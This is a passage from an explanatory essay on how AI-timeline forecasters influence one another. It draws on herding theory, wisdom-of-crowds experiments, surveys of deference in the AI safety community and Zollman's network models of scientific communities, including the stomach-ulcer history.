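Forecasters may also agree because they are protecting their reputations rather than saying what they believe. Being wrong alone can hurt a reputation more than being wrong with everyone else, and Scharfstein and Stein (1990) explained why in *Herd Behavior and Investment*. If able people tend to see the same evidence, someone who errs alone looks less competent than someone who errs with the rest, who may just have been unlucky. A forecaster who cares about her reputation will therefore stay near the consensus even when her evidence is against it. Economists call this reputational herding.

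Suppose the consensus is that AI will arrive before 2035, and a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that it will arrive later. She would lose one unit of reputation if she were wrong along with everyone else, and three if she were wrong alone. Her expected loss is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 if she repeats the consensus and 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 if she dissents. She therefore does better by repeating the consensus unless she is more than 75% sure that it is wrong. When she repeats it, other people count her as another supporter.

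Forecasters also have an incentive to stand out, because one who alone proves right can become famous. If being right alone would gain her five units, a forecaster does better by dissenting whenever she gives the later date more than a one-third chance. She might therefore publicly predict late arrival while privately thinking early arrival nearly twice as likely. If some forecasters conform and others dissent to stand out, a community could show a seemingly healthy amount of disagreement that is poor evidence of what its members believe.

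Rewards for standing out can help a group. *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* (Bazazi, von Zimmermann and colleagues, 2019) cites theoretical work on contests that reward only the most accurate forecasters. Contestants in these models give less weight to information that everybody has, which keeps the group's average from counting it too many times.

Their own experiment suggests that forecasters can converge without caring about reputation. In 23 small groups, 141 people marked places on a map of London, with two tries at each question. On some questions, they saw their group's average position before the second try. When they were rewarded for their own accuracy, seeing the average drew them towards it and made the group's average answer worse. When the reward depended on the group's accuracy, seeing the average changed neither the spread of answers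 nor the group's error. Forecasting AI has little in common with marking places on a map, but forecasters who want the best answer for themselves also have good reason to use other people's answers.

### What seeing other people's estimates does

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) ran the best-known experiment on this question, reported in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*. They put 144 students in Zurich into groups of twelve and asked each student six factual questions, such as how many murders were registered in Switzerland in 2006. Students answered each question five times. After each round, they saw the group's average for two of the questions, everyone's answers for another two, and nobody else's answers for the remaining two. The researchers paid students only for accuracy, so students earned nothing by conforming for its own sake.

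There were 198 murders, but some guesses were so high that the ordinary average of the first guesses was 838. The researchers therefore analysed the logarithms of the guesses, so that a guess ten times too high counted the same as one ten times too low. The average calculated this way, called the geometric mean, was 174.

Students who saw other people's answers moved closer together. Madirolas and de Polavieja (2015), in *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*, reanalysed the data and found that the standard deviation of the logarithms of their answers fell by about a third. On average, students gave slightly more than half the weight to what they had learned from others. Lorenz and colleagues found no significant reduction in the error of the group's average answer.

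They also measured how central the truth was among each group's twelve answers. A group scored 6 if the truth lay between its sixth- and seventh-largest answers, and 0 if it lay outside all of them. Groups whose members saw others' answers scored about one point lower than groups whose members didn't, yet their members became more confident compared with students who had worked alone. A planner who consulted one of these groups at the end would have heard answers that were closer together, from more confident people, with the truth nearer the edge of the range.

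But the students had good reason to feel more confident, because seeing other people's answers had made them individually more accurate, as Farrell pointed out in a published comment. In *Reply to Farrell*, Rauhut (2011) accepted this and explained it with the diversity prediction theorem, which implies that if the average stays where it is and people move towards it, their average squared error has to fall. He was concerned that an outside decision-maker who hears confident experts give somewhat different answers will tend to assume that the truth lies in between, without realising how much the experts have influenced one another.

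Individuals can improve even while the group's average gets worse. Pilgrim and Becker (2024), in *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy*, derive the relation from the same theorem:

*change in average individual error = change in the group's error + change in variance*

The scattered group from the previous section forecast 2028, 2031, 2034 and 2047, and AI arrived in 2031. Suppose its members had talked and all settled on 2037. The squared error of their average would have risen from 16 to 36, but the average squared error of the individuals would have fallen from 68.5 to 36. It would have fallen only because the person who had said 2047 moved closer to 2031, while the other three moved further away.

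Pilgrim and Becker reanalysed 2,236 trials from six earlier papers, including the Zurich experiment, and found that the spread of answers fell in 90% of them. People who revised their answers were usually more likely to improve them than to make them worse, even in most settings where the group's average got worse. The exception was groups in which one person had far more influence than the others. When the average got worse in those groups, revising improved people's answers no more often than chance. The most accurate people also gained from revising.

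*The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy* (Gürçay, Mellers and Baron, 2014) is often cited as evidence against Lorenz and colleagues, but the two experiments conflict less than they seem to. Students answered 16 questions privately, discussed each one online for 90 seconds in groups of eight to ten, and then answered privately again. Their second answers were significantly more accurate on 12 of the questions, while students who worked alone didn't improve on any. This too is a result about individual accuracy, and the answers also moved closer together on more than 80% of the questions, which by itself would reduce the average individual error.

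### When influence improves the group's average

A group's average does sometimes improve. In *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) randomly assigned people to one of two kinds of network or to a control group. The group's average became more accurate in the decentralised network, where everyone's estimates reached the same number of people. Social influence made the average less accurate in the centralised network, where one person had far more influence than the rest.

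Averages can improve in this way because more accurate people tend to give less weight to other people's forecasts. Suppose AI arrives in 2031 and three people forecast 2032, 2040 and 2042, for an average of 2038. If the first person doesn't move and the other two go halfway to the average, the forecasts become 2032, 2039 and 2040, and the average falls to 2037. It improves without any new evidence about AI because the most accurate person now has more influence on it. If the person who said 2042 were the one who didn't move, the average would get worse.

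Discussion of AI timelines looks more like the centralised network, since a few groups publish forecasts that much of the community reads. That isn't always a disadvantage. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and found that the better kind of network depended on people's starting estimates. Decentralised influence gave the smaller error when these estimates roughly followed a bell curve, and centralised influence did when they had a long tail of very high values.

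A long tail matters because a few extreme answers can dominate an average. If four people say 2030, 2032, 2035 and 2100, their average is about 2049. If everyone instead adopted the answer of one member picked at random, the group would have a three in four chance of settling on a year between 2030 and 2035. Those years are much more accurate than 2049 if AI arrives in the early 2030s, but less accurate if it arrives in 2060. A survey-taker could protect the result from the extreme answer just as well by reporting the median, 2033.5, and nobody would have to change their forecast.

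Mavrodiev, Tessone and Schweitzer (2012), in *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds*, reached a similar conclusion with a computer model of the Zurich experiment. When people in the model see the ordinary average, the high guesses pull everyone's guesses up. This helps if the group started too low but does harm if it started too high. In Zurich, the geometric mean of the first guesses was too low on all six questions, so some upward pull was useful. AI forecasters can see whether their dates have a long tail, but they can't know whether the group is starting too early or too late.

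Nearly all of this evidence comes from questions whose answers somebody already knew. Adjodah, Leng and colleagues (2021) came closer to real forecasting in *Accuracy-Risk Trade-Off Due to Social Learning in Crowd-Sourced Financial Predictions*. Over seven three-week rounds, 2,037 finance professionals predicted the closing prices of shares, oil or gold, then revised their predictions after seeing other people's predictions and the price history. In the round that ended on the day of the Brexit vote, learning from others led to more accurate predictions. This was only one round, and the experiment had no group that saw only the price history. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that influence must do harm when uncertainty is high.

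### Why the first estimates should come before the discussion

Discussion usually helps the people who take part but can make their average less accurate, so a community should collect estimates both before and after it. The first set shows how far people's views differed before they influenced one another, and the second reflects what they learned. Lorenz and colleagues concluded that estimates made without social influence are valuable, and a group that collects them first can still benefit from discussion.

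In the basic form of the Delphi method, which Dalkey and Helmer proposed in 1963, group members give their estimates and reasons privately, a moderator circulates them without names, and everyone can then revise. Anonymity gives members less reason to stay near the consensus to protect their reputations. Gürçay and colleagues cite a review by Rowe and Wright which found that the method generally did better than both ordinary discussion and groups whose members worked independently. They also cite an earlier study in which people who saw one another's reasons as well as their estimates became more accurate than people who saw only the estimates.

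Forecasters of AI timelines would write down their full distributions before reading other people's latest forecasts, and name the reports they relied on most. Someone combining the forecasts could then see that ten dates came from one report and count that report once. Without the list of reports, collecting forecasts privately wouldn't prevent double counting, because ten people can each read the same report on their own. A forecaster who has followed the timelines debate for years can also no longer give an estimate that others haven't influenced. At best, she can say how far her date would move if a particular report turned out to be wrong.

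## How far do people in AI safety take their timelines from one another?

Sam Clarke suspected that most people who stated an AI timeline hadn't worked it out for themselves. In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to* (2022), written for the online forums where much of the AI safety community holds its debates, he observed that people liked to ask one another for their timelines but seldom said how they had arrived at them. He worried that all of the community's knowledge came from the same ten or so people, while everyone treated everyone else's date as an independent impression. Ten was only an example, but if ten people's errors had a correlation of 0.5, their forecasts would carry about as much information as those of 1.8 independent forecasters, however many others repeated their dates.

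Clarke expected people to become overconfident because they would think they had more evidence than they did. A community that keeps hearing the same dates could come to believe it has mostly worked out the question. He also expected small groups of people who talk to one another a lot to converge on a date for no good reason, though he thought this might sometimes help, since different groups would then do serious work on different assumptions. And he expected people to defer badly, because it is hard to choose whom to trust and people don't have to defend their choice if they never say whose date they are using.

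### Whom forum users said they followed in 2022

Kokotajlo suggested a survey to find out whom people deferred to on AI timelines. In October 2022, 91 users of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum ranked the three sources they deferred to most. They could also name themselves, meaning they relied on their independent impression. Clarke and McCaffary published the results in *Deference on AI timelines* (2023).

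The two most common answers were "myself" and Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 model was then the most detailed public forecast. Each came up at least twice as often as any other answer. Next came Kokotajlo, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Holden Karnofsky of the funder Open Philanthropy. Respondents named each of these four at least roughly twice as often as anyone further down the list. When Clarke and McCaffary gave three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third, the order changed a little but the general picture did not.

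Clarke and McCaffary grouped together people whose views depend on similar assumptions or arguments, which put these five people in three clusters. The first contained Christiano, Karnofsky, and Cotra and her model, the second contained Yudkowsky and MIRI, and the third contained Kokotajlo. Apart from the respondents' own impressions and the many names that few of them mentioned, the community's timelines therefore came from about three sources rather than five.

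The large number of people who named themselves may overstate how common independent views are. One commenter had expected fewer such answers, and suggested that people with their own views were keener to respond because it's cool to have them. Another thought some people would avoid admitting, even anonymously, that they had no view of their own, and proposed retitling the results "Who do people claim to defer to?" One forum user, who thought they had probably answered "myself", later wrote that what they had called their own view was partly confusion, partly disagreement with other people's methods, and partly beliefs picked up from the people around them. Cotra's and Kokotajlo's dates still influenced them a lot, though they would have given those forecasts less weight if they were seeing them for the first time.

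The survey also recorded only whom respondents said they deferred to, not whom those sources deferred to in turn. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 100 people answer, of whom 40 name Cotra, 30 name themselves and 30 name somebody else. If 15 of those who named themselves have absorbed Cotra's date without noticing, and ten of those who named somebody else follow someone who follows her, then 65 people have her date, though only 40 named her. A commenter on the survey suspected that some of the less popular sources did defer to the popular ones.

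Clarke and McCaffary were cautious about their results. Anyone could respond, so the 91 respondents probably weren't typical even of forum users. The form had no question about how much weight people gave to each source, so someone who had moved a year towards Cotra's date and someone who had copied it would have given the same answer. There is also no clear line between deferring to an argument and having checked it for oneself, and respondents may have drawn it in different places. The survey took place a month before the release of ChatGPT, so it can't show whom people follow today.

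### Did deference make timelines too long or too short?

A list of names doesn't show whether deference makes a community's timelines shorter or longer. Kokotajlo and the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued about this in the comments on Kokotajlo's forum question *What will the twenties look like if AGI is 30 years away* (2021). The question was for people with "long" timelines, by which Kokotajlo meant twenty years or more. Ngo objected that this wording treated a radical position as the default and would give people a mistaken impression of general consensus. He said that the most comprehensive investigation put the median 35 years away, that surveys of machine-learning experts gave even later dates, and that hardly anyone had publicly made a solid case for less than twenty years. He feared that if people took such short timelines to be the consensus, they might start an information cascade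 towards early arrival.

Kokotajlo denied that he had claimed a consensus, and the two agreed to give numbers in future instead of calling timelines long or short. He agreed that cascades were a big problem, but thought they had made timelines too *long*. He said that people who expected AGI within fifteen years often kept quiet about it, or were evasive about their arguments because they feared the details could be dangerous, and that the wider public considered early dates crazier than late ones. In one of his polls, people's independent impressions implied notably shorter timelines than their all-things-considered views.

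That poll came from *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (Kokotajlo, 2021), which asked readers to imagine that computers had become a trillion times faster in 2016 and to estimate the chance that someone would then have built transformative AI by the end of 2020. Kokotajlo defined this as AI that brings about a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. The poll didn't ask for a date, but a high answer implies a shorter timeline because it means that computing power is most of what is missing. Kokotajlo's own answer was 99% from the arguments alone and 90% after allowing for other people's judgement and for things he hadn't thought of.

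He also converted such answers into dates. Cotra's forecast corresponded to an answer of about 50%. Someone who accepts the rest of her model but answers 80% has to multiply the probabilities in the earlier half of her distribution by 80/50, or 1.6. Their median is then the year by which Cotra gave a 31% chance (50%/1.6), which was shortly after 2040 instead of shortly after 2050. The last two rows below extend his method to his own two answers.

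| Answer to the poll question | Chance Cotra gave of arrival by the new median year |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% (shortly after 2050) |
| 80% | 31% (shortly after 2040) |
| 90% | 28% |
| 99% | 25% |

Lowering an answer from 80% to 50% delays the median by about ten years, while lowering it from 99% to 90% hardly changes the median. Deference lowered Kokotajlo's answer by nine points, which would have made little difference to his median.

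Kokotajlo called the poll weak evidence. It appeared below a long argument for a high answer, and readers chose whether to take part. He had expected many answers of 10% or 20% and even more of about 50%, and was surprised that everyone seemed to agree with him. After talking to people, he found several who would have answered below 80%, so the poll had missed at least some people who disagreed.

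A gap between the two kinds of view doesn't prove a cascade, either. People may have been right to move towards their colleagues' later dates, unless those colleagues had taken those dates from one another or from a single source.

The exchange includes a small example of how such a source can get garbled. Kokotajlo thought Cotra's report gave a median of 2050, perhaps since lowered to about 2045. Ngo looked it up and found 2055, and neither knew why it had changed. Both men followed the subject closely. Someone who had heard the number in conversation could easily have been ten years out.

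The direction of this effect may well have reversed since then. In 2021 the best-known detailed forecast gave a date around 2050, so people who deferred to it would have adopted that date. The best-known forecasts of 2026 are much earlier, so deferring to them would make timelines shorter. Some people in the field now complain that most funding for work on AI risk is based on the assumption that AGI will arrive within ten years, and that many who share this assumption could give no clear reason for it except that everyone else seems to believe it.

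### What people in the field have said since

*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) collects 17 interviews with AI safety experts, including Cotra and Ngo, from March 2023 to February 2024. When the interviewer asked what mistakes the community had made, among the most common answers were that it was too insular and did too little independent thinking. Opinions varied a lot, though, and there was no consensus.

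The interviewer also found the experts more divided than an outsider might expect. For instance, seven thought that the first human-level AI would be broadly similar to the language models of the time, while four leaned towards something quite different. This is consistent with the complaint about independent thought, because the interviewer had asked people to answer from their own understanding without deferring. That brings out differences that their all-things-considered views might have hidden. The interviewer had also picked people partly for their diversity of opinion and partly for their seniority. Senior people are more likely to be the ones others follow, so their disagreements are weak evidence of how most of the community arrives at its dates.

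*Why should I have opinions about AI timelines* (March 2026) describes how its author stopped thinking independently about AGI for a while because the subject is frightening and hard. The author also points out that nobody is going to derive a timeline from first principles. Even a forecaster who builds her own model will take METR's measurements and other people's figures for the cost of computing power on trust, though she can still decide for herself what to conclude from them.

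### How to tell copying from a shared response to evidence

When many people shorten their timelines in the same month, they may be following one another, or they may all have read the same good study. It is hard to tell which from the dates alone.

One way to find out whether people take their timelines from one another is to ask for their reasons. Alexander gives his in *My AI Opinions*. He argues that AI is in a sense already smart enough for most knowledge work, because it can answer questions in quantum physics. He says it is held back because it gets confused, makes things up, and is bad at acting on its own and understanding its situation. He takes METR's time horizons, among other evidence, to suggest that it is improving. Readers can dispute any step of this argument, which they couldn't do if he had only said "2034".

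But people can adopt someone else's argument along with the date, so it is more informative to ask what would change their forecast. METR's correction of March 2026 was a natural experiment. People who had extended the time-horizon series themselves had a reason to move their dates by a few months as soon as METR announced the mistake, while people who had taken their dates from a prominent forecaster had no reason to move until that forecaster did. A shift of a few months is hard to detect in such broad forecasts, so it would take a much larger correction to tell the two groups apart.

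Timing can also help show whom a forecaster is responding to. The AI Futures Project published its much shorter timelines on 10 November 2026, after METR's assessment of Anthropic. Someone who read the assessment and revised her forecast before that date was responding to METR. Someone who revised it on the 11th could have been responding to either, and many people probably learned what METR had found from the AI Futures Project's summary. The evidence would be clearer if a prominent forecaster changed his date without new data or argument. If many other people then moved their dates in the same direction, they would be deferring to him.

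Convergence between forecasters doesn't by itself show that one influenced the other, because shared evidence can also bring forecasts closer together. For example, a prominent forecaster might say 2030 and a less well-known one 2040. If both read a new study that points to 2032 and give it half the weight, their forecasts move to 2031 and 2036, which are five years apart. If there is no study and the less well-known forecaster moves halfway to the prominent one, the forecasts are 2030 and 2035, which are also five years apart.

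| | Prominent forecaster | Less well-known forecaster | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2030 | 2040 | 10 years |
| After both read the study | 2031 | 2036 | 5 years |
| After one defers to the other | 2030 | 2035 | 5 years |

The gap halves in both cases, but the prominent forecaster moves only if there is a study, so it helps to check who moved. Between 2023 and early 2026, Kokotajlo's distribution for the automation of remote work moved later and Erdil's moved earlier. If one had simply been following the other, only one would have moved. They may have learned from the same events, or each may have given some weight to the other's view, but we can't tell which from the dates.

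Comparing groups that have little contact gives better evidence. The thousands of AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues gave earlier dates in 2023 than in 2022, and most of them can't have been following AI safety forums. Forecasts on Metaculus also moved earlier. The obvious explanation is that both groups saw what the new language models could do, so at least some of the general shift towards earlier dates was a response to evidence.

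However, the groups remained far apart. *Big Picture AI Safety* lists median forecasts for roughly human-level AI from about the time of the interviews: 2047 among 1,714 AI researchers, 2031 among 154 forecasters on Metaculus, and 2032 among 313 on Manifold, a prediction market. The agreement between Metaculus and Manifold only weakly confirms either forecast, because their users can see each other's numbers and many probably read the same people. Forecasting enthusiasts may expect human-level AI sooner than AI researchers do because they have copied one another, or because they have thought harder about the question. The surveys also differed in wording.

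People could all base their timelines on evidence and still be wrong. Daniel Filan, one of the researchers interviewed, recalled that many people once expected the first generally intelligent system to resemble AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, because that was the breakthrough everyone was excited about. Now they expect it to resemble a language model, and he thought they might be making the same mistake. People can make this mistake without copying one another if they all overrate the latest success.

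### Reporting one's own impression separately

These tests would be much easier if forecasters published two dates, their independent impression and their all-things-considered view. If people's impressions were far apart and their final views close together, the agreement would have come from deference. If their impressions were already close, the agreement would have come from shared evidence or from influence they hadn't noticed.

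Publishing both dates also keeps people from deferring to one another repeatedly. Suppose two forecasters have independent impressions of 2030 and 2040. Each gives half the weight to their average, 2035, so they announce 2032.5 and 2037.5. A month later, each sees that the other's date has moved closer. If they mistake these dates for independent impressions and again go halfway to the average, they announce 2033.75 and 2036.25. Their disagreement has fallen from ten years to two and a half, although neither has learned anything since the first exchange. Had they also published their impressions, each could have seen that the other's hadn't changed and had no reason to move again.

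In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Clarke proposes that people without time to form their own view say whose view they are using and how, instead of saying "median 2040". For example, one person might say that she put her own numbers into Cotra's model after half an hour's thought and got a median of 2030, but doesn't know whether she accepts all of the model's assumptions. Another might say that he defers to Cotra because Cotra seems to have thought about the question the most. A third might say that she has no view and doesn't know whom to defer to. Clarke also suggests that anyone who asks for a timeline should ask how the person arrived at it.

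Forming an independent impression needn't take years. One person who commented on Clarke's proposal was surprised at how seriously people took Cotra's model, which he thought greatly overestimated the computing power needed. He spent a couple of days gathering data and built a simple model, which he now relies on. It may be worse than Cotra's, but readers can tell how he reached his date.

Few forecasters regularly publish both their independent impression and the estimate they reach after taking other people's views into account. Kokotajlo did so in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, where he called his own impression of 99% "obviously overconfident" and gave 90% as his actual answer. A commenter on Ord's essay about broad timelines usually states probabilities close to their independent impression, to avoid starting a cascade. They give about even odds that AI will fully automate AI research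 within five years. Taking other people's views into account would make their distribution a little wider and its median later, while also raising the chance of very early arrival. But they find it hard to separate their own impression from other people's views completely, because it came partly from talking to many people.

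## Does a research field do better if it goes on disagreeing for a while?

When forecasters publish their independent impressions, others can see how much evidence the group has. Agreement can also affect what evidence a group collects next. Scientists mostly work on the approach they think best. Once they all favour the same one, nobody tests the alternatives, so they may never find out if they chose wrongly.

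The philosopher Kevin Zollman, in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), illustrates the danger with four medical researchers comparing a new treatment with an old one. They understand the old treatment well, so only work on the new one can show which is better. They put the chance that the new treatment is better at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. Each uses the treatment she favours, so only the last two test the new one. The new treatment is better, but each test has a 40% chance of wrongly favouring the old one, so the chance that both tests mislead is 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%.

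A misleading result has a probability of 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. By Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability, each such result multiplies a researcher's odds that the new treatment is better by two-thirds. The most confident researcher starts with odds of 0.66/0.34, or 1.94. Two misleading results lower them to 0.86, a probability of 46%. The other three researchers end up at 32%, 30% and 18%. All four are now below 50%, so they use the old treatment, get no more evidence about the new one and never correct the mistake.

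If the most confident researcher had seen only her own result, she would still have been 56% confident and would have run another test. That test would have had a 60% chance of favouring the new treatment, and a favourable result would have put her back at 66%. The group would have done better if she hadn't heard about her colleague's result, even though it was honest and she used it correctly.

### Who hears from whom

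Zollman's full model, which he took from the economists Bala and Goyal, repeats these steps with random starting beliefs. In each round, every researcher uses the treatment she thinks better on a batch of patients. She then looks at her own results and those of her neighbours in a network, and updates her belief by Bayes' rule. Neighbours share their results, unlike the people in an information cascade, who see only one another's choices. A simulation ends when everybody has gone back to the old treatment or everybody is more than 99.99% sure the new one is better.

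Zollman compared three networks of researchers. In a ring, each researcher hears from two neighbours. A wheel is a ring in which one researcher also exchanges results with everyone else. In a complete network, everyone hears from everyone. He ran 10,000 simulations of each network, and the new treatment was better in all of them. Researchers settled on it most often in the ring and least often in the complete network. When ten researchers each treat 1,000 patients a round, and the success rates are 50.1% for the new treatment and 50% for the old, they settle on the new one about 97% of the time in the ring and 89% in the complete network.

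The ring does better because a run of misleading results reaches only two other people, and the rest go on testing the new treatment. But good results also spread slowly. When Zollman tried every possible network of six researchers, success rates ranged from roughly 80% to 90%, and the average time to success from a few hundred rounds to more than a thousand. The more reliable networks were generally slower. Zollman doesn't say whether reliability or speed matters more, because that depends on how urgent the problem is and how harmful a mistake would be.

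### Stubborn researchers

In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, Zollman (2009) changed the model so that researchers are unsure about both methods, and varied how firmly they hold their starting beliefs. In this version, a starting belief works like a memory of earlier patients. Someone who starts as if she had seen four successes and four failures expects a method to work half the time. If it then works for 8 out of 12 patients, her estimate rises to 12/20, or 60%. After the same results, someone who starts as if he had seen forty of each raises his estimate only to 48/92, or about 52%.

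When starting beliefs were weak, the ring again did best. As Zollman made them stronger, the complete network improved and the ring got worse, until the complete network did better. Stubborn researchers can hear everyone's results without abandoning a method too early because of a few bad ones. But in a ring they see too little evidence to change their minds, and many of these groups still hadn't agreed after 10,000 rounds.

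| | Weak starting beliefs | Very strong starting beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone hears from everyone | Agree quickly, but more often on the worse method | Agree more slowly, and more often on the better method |
| Each hears from two neighbours | Agree slowly, and more often on the better method | Often fail to agree |

Zollman counts it as a failure if the group never agrees, because some members are then still using the worse method. He concludes that a field needs *transient diversity*, meaning disagreement that lasts long enough for people to test the alternatives and then ends.

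### The cause of stomach ulcers

Zollman's historical example is the search for the cause of peptic ulcers, which are sores in the lining of the stomach or upper intestine. From the late nineteenth century, some researchers blamed bacteria and others blamed stomach acid. Several saw bacteria in the stomachs of people and animals, and there were reports of successful treatment with antibiotics. But antacids also relieved the symptoms. In 1954 the American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer published a study of stomach tissue from more than 1,000 people. He found no bacteria and concluded that contamination explained the earlier sightings. But the stain he used was poor at showing the bacterium that causes ulcers. A silver stain would have shown it much better, but researchers used silver mainly on nerve tissue.

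According to the usual account, nearly everyone then stopped looking for bacteria. John Lykoudis, a Greek doctor, began treating ulcer patients with antibiotics in 1958, reportedly with great success. He could not publish his results, and the authorities eventually fined him. By 1978, gastroenterologists widely reported that reducing acid controlled ulcers but did not cure them, because the symptoms returned when treatment stopped.

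The following year, Robin Warren saw the bacteria in a human stomach. He and Barry Marshall had trouble convincing their colleagues, most of whom accepted Palmer's conclusion. Out of frustration, Marshall drank a solution of the bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*, fell ill, and cured himself with antibiotics. Other researchers later replicated the pair's findings, and in 2005 Warren and Marshall won the Nobel Prize. Zollman estimates that the delay led to thirty years of inferior treatment. During that time, patients took drugs that only held their ulcers in check, or had surgeons cut the nerve that controls acid secretion, when antibiotics could have cured many of them.

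But Palmer may not deserve so much of the blame. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, analysed 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from 1943 to 1953, the decade before his study came out. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and only one discussed them in any detail, while 145 mentioned acid. Most researchers had apparently already given up on bacteria. Early supporters of the idea had blamed the wrong bacteria, and others couldn't reproduce their results. Treatments that reduced acid seemed to work, and many doctors had come to think stress was the main cause.

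Radomski and colleagues also point out that when many people read a flawed study, more of them have a chance to notice the flaw. A 1940 paper that Palmer cited had already warned that stains like his were unsuitable. Radomski and colleagues' search left out work in other languages, and citation records from the period are too sparse to show how many people relied on Palmer. But they doubt that historians will easily find another case in which a field dropped a correct theory because misleading results spread too widely. The ulcer case still shows that a field can neglect a correct idea for decades, greatly harming patients, but it is weak evidence that too much communication among researchers caused the neglect.

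### How hard the problem has to be

The new treatment in Zollman's simulations has only a tiny advantage. When the success rates are 50.1% and 50%, a batch of 1,000 patients points to the wrong treatment about 46% of the time, which is little better than a coin toss. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor reran the simulations with larger advantages and more researchers for *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017), and the benefit of fewer links between researchers shrank or disappeared.

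| Researchers | Success rate of the new treatment (old treatment: 50%) | Chance that one batch misleads | Ring's lead over the complete network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50.1% | 46% | About 8 points |
| 10 | 51% | 25% | Under 2 points |
| 10 | 52.5% | 5% | None |
| 100 | 50.1% | 46% | 0.9 points |

With 100 researchers, those in the complete network reached the right answer in 99.12% of simulations and took 20 rounds on average. Those in the ring reached it every time but took 1,977 rounds. The ring therefore took about a hundred times as long to avoid an error that occurred in less than 1% of the complete network's simulations.

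Rosenstock and colleagues never found the complete network doing better in this model. But the ring had a real advantage only when the two treatments were nearly equal, there were few researchers, and each collected little data per round. Good evidence is hardest to get in those situations, so it would be strange to advise people to share less of it. Rosenstock and colleagues prefer other remedies, such as having some researchers keep investigating an approach that looks less promising, or having a field demand more data before it accepts or rejects a theory.

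They also examined a related model by Kummerfeld and Zollman in which researchers sometimes try the option they think is worse. The ring did better than the complete network when researchers did this 5% of the time, but worse when they did it 35% of the time. If somebody is always testing the alternatives, people gain by hearing as many of the results as possible.

Zollman's own view has become more qualified. In *Beliefs and Social Networks*, Zollman (2025) accepts that diversity has little value when a problem is easy, and that many ways of preserving it have serious drawbacks. In *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, Wu and O’Connor (2022) show that the experimental evidence is mixed. They describe an experiment by Derex and Boyd in which teams of six developed technologies in stages. Teams whose members saw every innovation failed to discover the most advanced technologies,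 while less connected teams were much more likely to discover them. But Mason and Watts found that groups with fewer connections generally did worse at solving problems.

### Keeping alternatives alive without hiding results

Wu and O'Connor think limiting communication between scientists usually does more harm than good, because it slows learning and can divide a field into camps that never agree. They make an exception for short periods of separation. The Event Horizon Telescope project, for example, had four teams produce images of the same black hole separately before comparing them. The similarity of the images was better evidence because the teams hadn't influenced one another, and the same is true of similar forecasts written down before a discussion.

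Wu and O'Connor's preferred remedy is funding. A researcher who tests an unpromising method risks her time and career, while everybody gains from what she learns, so researchers left to themselves will probably do too little of this work. Funders can correct for this by giving most of their money to the approaches that look best and smaller amounts to the others. Wu and O'Connor suggest long-term grants for laboratories that can't easily change subject, and compensation for people who take on riskier projects. When experts disagree about which projects are promising, a funder could choose among the good applications by lottery, perhaps with better odds for the approaches experts prefer.

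Funding of this kind works even if everyone in the field agrees, so it doesn't depend on stubborn researchers or poor communication. It also avoids some of the harm disagreement does when it lasts too long. While doctors disagree about a treatment, some patients get the worse one. Companies can also exploit the uncertainty, as the tobacco industry did when it funded research on asbestos to create doubt about whether smoking was a main cause of lung disease.

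### Do AI timelines fit the model?

The researchers in Zollman's model learn about a treatment only by using it. In a footnote to his 2007 paper, Zollman notes that passive observers wouldn't have the same problem, because they could still get evidence about a theory after abandoning it. Researchers would also be safer if they could learn something about the new treatment by working on the old one.

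AI forecasters are mostly passive observers in this sense. Companies release new systems, and organisations such as METR measure them, regardless of what anyone has predicted. A single measurement can also be evidence for early arrival and against late arrival, or the reverse. If the whole community settles on 2030 and AI is still far from transformative in 2031, everyone will be able to see that the forecast was wrong.

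Suppose four forecasters give early arrival the same probabilities that the medical researchers gave the new treatment, and early arrival is correct. The first two pieces of evidence mislead them, so all four come to think late arrival more likely. But unlike the medical researchers, they keep getting evidence. If each new piece is independent and has a 60% chance of supporting early arrival, after a hundred more there is a 96% chance that even the most sceptical of the four will think early arrival more likely. Real evidence about AI is much less plentiful and independent than this, and it may come too late for people to prepare. Still, the forecasters can recover from their mistake, unlike the medical researchers, so the model gives little reason to keep forecasts from converging.

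Forecasters' beliefs can influence some of the evidence, because they affect what people choose to study. If everyone expects transformative AI within three years, few people may bother to collect economic data that take five years to become informative, though those data might have shown that the forecasts were too early. A community may therefore have good reason to fund several forecasting methods, even if it has no reason to preserve disagreement about the date.

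The argument applies more strongly to research programmes that people choose because of a timeline. Suppose AI safety researchers can either develop tests for current systems, which would produce results within months, or work on a theory of how to control much more capable ones, which would take ten years. If they all become convinced that such systems are three years away, they will probably drop the theory. They may later learn from progress in AI that they had the date wrong, but they can find out whether the theory works only if somebody works on it.

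Unlike the researchers in the model, these researchers dropped the theory because of their timelines, not because of poor results, so they have a reason to return to it if those timelines lengthen. But if they return after five years, they will finish at least five years later than if they had continued, and some of the people who understood the theory may have left the field.

It is hard to say whether AI safety is in the narrow range where transient diversity helps. The field is fairly small, and researchers get little clear evidence about which approaches would work on systems that don't exist yet. Both make the problem harder, as it was in the simulations where the ring did better. But some approaches may be so much better than others that researchers would discover this quickly however they communicated. Rosenstock and colleagues warn that nobody has a good sense of which real communities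 resemble which models.

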